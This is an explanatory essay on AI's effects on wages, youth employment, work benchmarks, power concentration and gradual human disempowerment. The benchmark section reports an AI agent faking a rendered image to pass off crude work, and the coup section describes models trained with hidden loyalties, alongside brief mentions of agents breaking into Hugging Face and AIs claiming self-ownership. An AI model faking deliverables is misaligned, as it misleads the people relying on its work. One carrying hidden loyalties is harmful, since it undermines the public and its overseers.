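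This protection depends on how many people can do the remaining work. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in how hard a task they can do. As automation advances, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, and everyone else earns only what a machine would cost to do the same work. The average wage could rise while most people's pay collapsed. The remaining tasks must also be essential. If only people could write sonnets, poets still wouldn't have that bargaining power, because the economy can grow without more sonnets.

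It is hard to know which tasks will remain for people. Korinek and Suh's optimistic scenario assumes that there is no limit to how difficult human work can be. For their pessimistic scenarios, they argue that a human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation, so machines with enough computing power should eventually match it. This is a reason to doubt that any task will stay out of machines' reach forever, but it doesn't show whether automating the last ones will take five years or a hundred.

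### Work that people want a person to do

Some services would remain scarce even if a machine could copy them perfectly, because customers want a human to provide them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, calls these services the "relational sector". If a mourner wants a priest who will also die one day, a machine cannot meet that need, so the price of computing does not limit the priest's pay.

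Workers' total pay then depends on how much people spend on such services. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60. Machines take over all work except these services, income grows to 1,000, and people spend a tenth of it on the services. Workers now receive 100, two thirds more than before, although their share of income has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent. If people spent only a hundredth of their income on the services, workers would receive 10 and lose five sixths of their pay.

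Restrepo doubts that the preference for people will survive when AI alternatives are very good. He imagines an AI therapist who knows you perfectly, never tires and has the skill of the world's best practitioners, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from superhuman doctors because they lacked "the human touch". The medical example is persuasive, since patients mainly want to get well. The argument is less persuasive for sport, where spectators have kept watching human chess players for decades even though programs beat them all. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws a more worrying comparison with horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than they once kept for work. Even if people still loved human singers and footballers, that demand might not provide work for everyone.

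Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society keeps them human after machines can do them, and find that wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs. They warn that reserving jobs this way may become hard to defend if machines turn out to be much fairer judges. In their model, slowing automation more generally also keeps wages growing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what it could have.

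### Who would receive the income?

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income vanishes only if machines can do all the essential work, whereas in Korinek and Suh's, wages can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment. How low wages fall depends on the price of computing and how much of it is needed to do a person's work. Even if wages fell below subsistence, people could avoid poverty by living on rents, dividends and benefits, but that would depend on who owned the machines and what governments did with the proceeds.

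Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation will probably make wages collapse, but still expect most people to be far better off. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in an optimistic conclusion. But they are right to distinguish wages from income. If workers end up with 1 per cent of income in the economy that grows from 100 to 1,000, their total falls from 60 to 10, while the owners' total rises from 40 to 990. A household with an average share of both wages and capital income becomes ten times richer, but one that lives entirely on wages loses five sixths of its income.

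Restrepo mentions that governments could tax the owners of computing and pay everybody a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute what it earns. Either remedy would mean rebuilding public finance because, as Korinek notes, current tax systems assume that people earn wages. People without wages might also lack the political influence to obtain such a share. Even if nobody went hungry, the distribution could be very unequal. Smith doubts that doctors and hairdressers would be content with a 10 per cent raise if a few owners of AI became "quadrillionaires".

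All these calculations assume that the income from machines goes to people. Smith's last worry is that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own themselves. Households would then receive none of the income the machines kept, and governments could redistribute it only by taxing the machines.

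## What has AI done to jobs so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The best evidence of harm concerns Americans in their early twenties who want office jobs, and economists disagree about whether AI is keeping them out.

### Two forecasts, ten years on

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required. They counted a job as high-risk if the model gave its occupation a more than 70 per cent chance of being automatable.

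Frey and Osborne's figure was therefore an estimate of what machines might become able to do, not of how many people employers would dismiss, though newspapers often reported it that way. The United States had about 136 million payroll jobs in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. The estimate also depended on the method used. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at 9 per cent in a study for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Their figure differed because they used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and found that people with the same job title do quite different things.

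Some of Frey and Osborne's predictions for individual occupations now look less accurate than their overall estimate. They gave writers and application developers only about a 4 per cent chance of being automatable, but these are now among the occupations where people use language models most.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, computers would read medical scans better than they did. Ten years have now passed. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by 48 per cent since 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses a lot of AI, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according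 to the *New York Times*.

Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Most of the AI tools they use look for one kind of problem in one kind of scan. Hinton later told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the direction, but radiologists' pay rose in the decade after he advised against training more of them.

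### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most influential study of jobs since ChatGPT's release, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It divides occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over. An occupation can therefore be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI.

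They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025.

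Firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but those already in these jobs left or lost them less often than before. The 19 per cent figure therefore does not mean that 19 per cent of young office workers lost their jobs. Basic pay hardly changed. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth elsewhere made up for most of the decline.

Several findings suggest that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment. The Stanford researchers used Anthropic's data on Claude use to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no similar decline in the second. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. It remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, so the end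 of the pandemic hiring boom in software cannot fully explain it.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduates with everyone else. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to the truth. But AI may be replacing what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. The researchers also found a gap in occupations that employ few graduates, which disrupted university courses would not explain.

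The 19 per cent is probably too high for the country as a whole. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, and the sample has too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap is within the survey's margin of error. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau has also changed how it weights the survey, which makes its totals hard to compare between years.

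### Was it remote work?

Working from home spread during the pandemic, shortly before ChatGPT's release, in many of the occupations that chatbots can help with. An accountant, for example, can work from home and use a chatbot for reports, while a bricklayer can do neither. If employers became reluctant to hire beginners they couldn't train in person, young accountants would struggle to find work even without language models.

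Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested whether AI or remote work explained the fall in junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI alone, occupations two standard deviations more exposed to it (roughly the gap between typical high- and low-exposure occupations) had a drop of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. Suitability for remote work, also taken alone, predicted a drop of the same size. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

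Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Economists at the New York Fed, part of the American central bank, found that youth unemployment began rising before AI was widely used, and that differences in exposure to AI did not explain young workers' difficulties. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than those in other occupations, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

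David Deming, a Harvard economist, thinks the simplest argument against blaming AI is the timing. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford researchers accept that exposed occupations were already losing ground by then. By mid-2020, young people's employment in those occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, was about 13 points above its usual level. It was back to normal by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. If the fall had only been the pandemic boom unwinding, it should have stopped in 2022.

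Remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but it is less clear why remote work would keep widening the gap into 2026, years after most offices had settled on their arrangements. Employers may have adjusted slowly. The two causes may also have worked together, as Deming's title suggests. A firm that has already broken a junior job into written tasks for someone at home can more easily give those tasks to AI.

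The best way to separate the effects of AI and remote work is to study jobs that are exposed to AI or can be done remotely, but not both. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but have to work in person, while family therapists can work remotely and are less exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs people cannot do from home, employment of young workers still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. Adjusting for remote work reduced their main estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with payroll records, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline.

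The remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified workers as junior by their role, while the Stanford group used payroll records and classified them by age. A 24-year-old in a senior role would count as junior only in the Stanford study.

### Why the studies can disagree without being wrong

Danish records are more reassuring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They used a method called difference-in-differences. If earnings rise by 5 per cent over two years both for people who use chatbots and for similar people who don't, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more to begin with.

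The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, although most employers in the occupations studied had encouraged the use of chatbots and workers said they were more productive. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent after two years, including in early-career jobs. The Danish data end before AI agents came into wide use, so they are evidence only about chatbots that answer questions. Denmark's labour market is also small, and American employers may behave differently.

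The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the whole American economy instead. Its researchers measure how fast the mix of occupations is changing, because they expect large-scale automation by AI to shrink the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations. After 33 months they found a broadly stable labour market, they reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their findings from June 2026 were similar, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. AI had a modest effect, and people who lost jobs exposed to AI were not out of work for longer than before.

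Young workers could still face a serious problem. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among that group comes to about 1 per cent of all jobs (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.19), which would be hard to see in a measure of the whole economy. Because the shortfall is such a small share of all jobs, the Stanford result is also not evidence that most workers are in danger.

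Young people's prospects may also have worsened for reasons unrelated to their occupation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people without degrees as well as among graduates, though those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* traces the decline in graduates' advantage to the 2010s. A general slowdown in hiring hurts new entrants most because they don't yet have jobs. It could explain why young people as a whole are struggling, while AI or remote work could still explain why those in exposed occupations are doing worse than the rest.

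None of these studies is an experiment, since nobody can give AI to a random half of a country's employers and keep it from the rest. The economist Jed Kolko called the research "collectively inconclusive", Good Morning America reported. The Stanford group describes its results as early indicators and does not claim to have measured what AI caused. In a February 2026 follow-up, it moved its estimate of when AI began to matter to 2024, from as early as 2022. The later date answers part of Deming's objection about timing, but it means that something else must explain the first two years of the decline.

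### How much of a real job can AI do?

Employment data lag behind what the newest AI systems can do. Two tests measure the systems' ability to do real work more directly, and they have given very different results.

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a sales forecast. Other professionals compared a model's result with a human's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time did as well as the human or better in nearly half the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-5.2, did so in about 71 per cent.

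The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects include building plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. Half took the freelancer more than eleven and a half hours, and half cost more than $200. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. GPT-5.2 passed on 2.5 per cent of projects.

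The same model could score 71 per cent on one test and 2.5 per cent on the other because the work and the standard both differ. GDPval samples the work a professional might do in a day, and most of its tasks require a single document, which a language model is well suited to write. A Remote Labor Index project may require a 3D model, a set of drawings and realistic pictures that all show the same house. An agent that gets nine files right but leaves the tenth corrupt fails the project. In early tests, nearly half of the failed projects were amateurish, and more than a third were incomplete.

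Scores on the harder test have since risen quickly. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 15.8 per cent in July 2026. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), published by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The best score has therefore doubled about every three months, which cannot continue for long because the maximum is 100 per cent. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, managed 21.3 per cent. With 240 projects the margin of error is about six points, so the lead is too large to be luck.

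Good judges are essential because the agents' work can look better than it is. In the July round, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures. It made a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a trial of an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. The AI judge accepted more partly because it struggled to operate the design software it needed to inspect the files. An employer who let one AI system approve another's work could also end up accepting poor work.

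The July results also cast doubt on the use of time horizons outside programming. METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but on these projects the agents were no less successful at longer jobs. They took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Even a score of 100 per cent would not mean that AI could replace every remote worker. The index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, physical work or results that take months to judge, and it covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the website that the freelancers came from. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly point out that in both tests somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down clearly, which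 is a large part of many jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. One small research group cannot represent the whole economy, but its tasks came with the context and habits of an actual workplace.

Workers can prepare more easily if AI improves gradually at most occupations than if it improves suddenly at a few. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI performed on more than 6,000 job tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps. However, the tasks all involved text, and continuous improvement can still be fast, as it was on the Remote Labor Index.

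### From ability to effect

An agent that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, an employer who spent the full amount each time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the $633 charged by the average freelancer in the test. At 41.3 per cent, the same budget would produce acceptable results for about $363 each. The employer would also have to pay someone to check the results, which takes skill when an agent may have faked a picture. Because of these costs, an impressive system can have little effect on employment, but that could change within months as success rates rise.

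Most firms have been slow to adopt AI. Employ America notes that only 3.7 per cent of American businesses in the Census Bureau's regular survey said they used it in September 2023. By mid-2026 the share was about a fifth, though by then the bureau had widened the question to cover use in any part of the business. Surveys of workers give much higher figures, approaching half, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Both can be right, because the business survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and because many people use a chatbot at work without their employer having a policy on it.

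Speeding up one task does not always lead to more finished products. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity far more than the number of software releases. This is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict, because the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain, and people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it with customers. A company therefore has a reason to keep its programmers and move them to the slow steps, at least until AI agents can do those too.

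Freelance work has fewer of these obstacles, because a client can use AI instead of a person for the next order without dismissing anyone. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), researchers from OpenAI and Upwork report that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers, and larger budgets for some projects do not help an illustrator whose clients have stopped hiring.

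In the Netherlands, the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations fell by about 15 per cent in a year, from 13,000 to 11,000, according to Welingelichte Kringen. The fall among all the self-employed was about 5 per cent. The larger fall may reflect both AI's effect on translators and designers and the start of a government crackdown on firms that passed off employees as freelancers. The national statistics office does not say how much each contributed.

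## Could people lose power and purpose even if no machine wants to rule?

Even if AI is only a tool, it matters who controls it, because a perfectly obedient machine could make its owner extremely powerful. People could also lose much of their influence without anyone trying to take it, if firms and governments stopped depending on them.

### Fewer people who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and engineers to keep the electricity on. When hardliners in Moscow tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, special forces would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would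 need far fewer people to cooperate.

A smaller group can also keep a secret more easily. If each member of a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand members (0.99^1000) and about 90 per cent with ten.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about several ways people could get such helpers, none of which requires a machine with aims of its own. A president could insist that the government's AI systems obey him personally, whatever the law requires. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which the army and the civil service would adopt without knowing. Or a few people at the leading company could keep for themselves a system much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

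They propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems. A system trained to refuse is no longer purely a tool, because it will sometimes disobey the person using it. Obedience lowers the risk that AI takes over but raises the risk that an owner uses it to seize power.

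A coup of this kind is still some way off, since robots cannot yet patrol a city and no army has handed its weapons over to software. But a leader would need to replace only the people most likely to refuse, and some of the groundwork is already visible. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced how six AI systems came into use in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that systems in democracies as well as autocracies had features that enable authoritarian rule. Systems directly controlled by a government's executive, especially in the army and security services, often escaped formal oversight. Where many bodies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

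Power could also concentrate through the market. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break. He calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome) and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Ted Chiang's claim about capitalism

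The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked Klein to imagine that the whole world was run like Denmark, with free health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then worry much less about new technology and could judge it on its merits, because they mostly fear that companies will use it to cut costs by laying them off.

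Chiang's account fits the worry about jobs well. A Danish truck driver who lost his job to a self-driving truck would have an easier time than the driver in Minnesota. Chiang's account also fits the poll in which more Americans feared people using AI to harm humanity than feared AI acting alone.

However, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Klein had asked about superintelligent machines that copy themselves, and Chiang's answer is weaker on that question. Competition for profit may help explain why OpenAI continued its hacking tests after warnings, but OpenAI gained nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. AI could also be misused for reasons other than private profit. For example, a government could use it to watch its citizens.

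The Danish example has another difficulty. Denmark pays for its welfare state largely by taxing people who work, and those people vote. If their work stopped being worth much, they would have only their votes to protect the welfare state that makes Chiang less afraid.

### Losing influence slowly

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future without a coup, a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an obvious case of misalignment. They consider the economy, the state and culture, which people steer on purpose by buying, voting and arguing. People also influence all three because, so far, none of them could run without people.

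People have economic power because they can strike, quit or refuse to buy. Threatening to quit gives workers no leverage if a machine can take over the next morning. Customers also lose influence as wages become a smaller share of income. If households' share of all spending fell from 60 per cent to 6, companies would mostly design products for other companies, data centres and governments, even if households were buying more than ever.

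The state's dependence on people limits even dictators. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million. An AI system could read everyone's messages without those employees, who might tell their families what they had read.

David Duvenaud, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued from history in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, since countries that educated and freed their people had better armies and richer economies.

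History only partly supports that claim. Plantation owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly, so being needed protects people only if they are free to withhold their work. The Soviet Union remained a dictatorship even though it needed educated engineers, and India became a democracy when most of its people were poor farmers. Being needed has probably helped ordinary people win rights, but it has not been enough by itself or the only way to win them.

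Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so an idea that ruins its believers usually has trouble spreading. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, fell from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If AI systems wrote most of the songs, news and arguments, and other AI systems chose which to promote, ideas could spread widely whether or not the people who absorbed them did well. This check on harmful ideas was never strong, as the history of tobacco advertising shows, but it would become weaker.

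When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, it can become harder to keep influence over the other two. Companies that earn more from automation can spend more on lobbying, and a government that relies on their taxes has a reason to listen. People who get most of their news and companionship from AI may come to see it as natural for machines to make more decisions. Both can lead to looser laws, which allow more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why people could not simply use the state to correct the economy, or use public opinion to correct the state.

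The same links can also work in people's favour. Voters who still have money and a free press can pass laws that protect their jobs, and those jobs help them keep their money. The links alone are therefore not a reason to expect harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect it because of competition between firms and between countries, the same pressure that Gwern expected to favour agents over tools.

### Countries that live on oil

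In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for evidence in countries that already earn their income without much help from their citizens. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government funded by oil or minerals has little to gain by building schools. Drago and Laine expect AGI to give governments and companies the same incentive, because machines will bring in the money whether or not people are educated, healthy or free.

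The incentive could weaken long before machines do everything. Suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $400,000, and taxes earnings at 30 per cent. The treasury gets back $120,000 and makes a profit. If AI halves what the education is worth to employers, the treasury gets back $60,000 and makes a loss, even though the child will still have a job.

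Drago and Laine's best comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which they take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. Oman built public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, child deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend money to placate their people, while other rulers take more for themselves.

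Norway did better than either. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and its national fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

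This is more encouraging than Drago and Laine make it sound, because several of the countries that lead in AI are old democracies. They reply that few states are as well governed as Norway, that freedom has declined worldwide for 19 years, and that AI differs from oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to guard and govern it. They also doubt that the threat of revolt, which helped the Omanis, would worry a ruler with drones and automatic surveillance.

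The evidence about oil is disputed. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its cases, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in Norway, Chile and Australia does not support the claim that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing, though that concerns industry and not how governments treat people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far in the other direction when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. It is more convincing when it proposes that governments pass taxes on AI use soon, while they still depend on their citizens and have a reason to share the proceeds.

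Pensioners are a better test of the theory than any oil state. They pay less tax than workers, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them. Pensioners vote, many of them paid contributions while they worked, and today's workers expect to retire too. A democracy can therefore support a large group it does not need for production, but it is unclear from this example what would happen if almost everybody belonged to that group and a few companies paid most of the taxes.

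Drago and Laine offer a way to check their prediction. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country. If that figure rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, while taxes on wages shrank, governments would be moving into the position Drago and Laine describe.

### Votes, shares and loyal machines

People without jobs would still have political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI agents act through companies with human owners, responds to the worry about lost influence by noting that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can keep voting rights while real power moves elsewhere. In its account, each time officials let a system decide without them, they lose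 some of the skill and standing they would need to overrule it later, until, for example, nobody in a ministry can say what is wrong with a budget the system drew up. This account is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether it is happening.

Duvenaud expects voters to elect one party after another that promises to protect people, and each to fail because other countries are automating. He also thinks democracies will find protest harder to tolerate. At present most people have to go to work, so they cannot block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do and AI to help them organise, he told Wiblin, governments would restrict their freedom to avoid collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose political power because they had become so good at using it. A government might just as easily give in to the protesters.

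Property is another protection, because if people own the machines, the profits belong to them. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but largely missed out on the new wealth. He also points to kings, who lost their power even though they kept their palaces. The royal example supports him less than it seems to, because people usually resist losing what they own, and English kings did not lose power without noticing. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and his son James II fled the country.

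Duvenaud worries more about what happens after a long period of comfort. A family might live in luxury on an acre of land while the machine economy doubles repeatedly. Once land or energy became scarce, the government might come to see the family as selfish for holding an acre that could support a vast number of artificial minds. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of the income forever.

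Another objection is that well-behaved AI would solve the problem. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that letting AI make decisions could be very good if its aims match ours, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. He also argues that people could deal with problems as they arise. He is much more worried about coups and misaligned AI, which he considers much more likely than gradual disempowerment.

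An AI that serves its user faithfully can still contribute to a result that no user wants. Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to keep people in charge of their economies. If both keep people in charge, each gets a benefit of 10. If only one automates fully, it gets 12 and its rival gets 4. If both automate, each gets 6. A loyal AI adviser in either country will recommend automation, because it gives that country more whatever the rival does. Both countries then end up with 6 instead of 10. Davidson's hopes depend on a way to avoid this outcome. AI advisers might also help the two governments negotiate a treaty and check that both sides keep it.

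It is also hard to say what a caring AI should care about. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recalls the warning of Alexis de Tocqueville, a nineteenth-century French writer on democracy, about a mild and watchful power that looks after its people and keeps them in "perpetual childhood". The paper argues that a single AI agent with a correct measure of human welfare would have an incentive to provide such care, because losing the ability to overrule the agent would lower people's measured welfare only a little.

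Letting a machine decide is harmless as long as people can take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI run its buses has lost nothing important if it can dismiss the operator after the next election. By this standard, the risk depends on whether people keep the knowledge, legal powers and spare capacity to take a job back.

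Some critics say the argument requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, because workers in the last essential jobs could have great bargaining power. But people could lose influence earlier, as the example of the school suggests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so those outside such teams could fall behind while many people still have important work.

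The broadest criticism so far comes from the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process down. He argues that people react to what they expect, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore change politics long before AI had replaced most workers, a break he calls a "social singularity".

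The polls partly support Jedlička, since most Americans already want their government to act. Opposition does not always win, and he does not claim that it will. He expects that events could take different paths and change direction, sometimes through serious conflict. His criticism is strongest against the word "gradual", because people who notice that they are losing influence may fight while they still have bargaining power. That could preserve their influence or give a frightened government an excuse to take it away.

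### Unneeded is not the same as worthless

A person does not have to be useful to have value, unlike a hammer, which is valuable only for what people can do with it. The government in Duvenaud's story is therefore wrong to resent the family on its acre.

The distinction does not make people safe, since governments have failed to make it before. But it does separate two problems: the political one of how unneeded people could protect themselves, and the personal one of what they would do all day.

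John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law, welcomes the end of work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most jobs are bad for people because they are insecure, take up too much of life and put workers under somebody else's control. But he worries about automation outside work. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, people may become passive recipients of whatever the machines provide.

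Danaher considers merging people with machines so that people can keep up, but he prefers a life built largely around games, in a broad sense that includes crafts and virtual worlds. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would not be an achievement. The difficulty is the point of the game, so people can still find it worth playing when a machine plays better.

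In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes a world in which people don't need to work from one in which they don't need to do anything. In the second, people wouldn't need to run to get fit because a pill would do it, and a robot might be better than a parent at settling a crying child. The hobbies that fill a retirement today could also lose their purpose.

He thinks a good life would still be possible. Pleasure and beauty need no further purpose, and people can do things because they enjoy them. They can also set goals that exclude a machine's help, like a climber who refuses a helicopter. Other people's wishes can create purposes too, as when a girl wants her father to come to her concert and no robot can go in his place.

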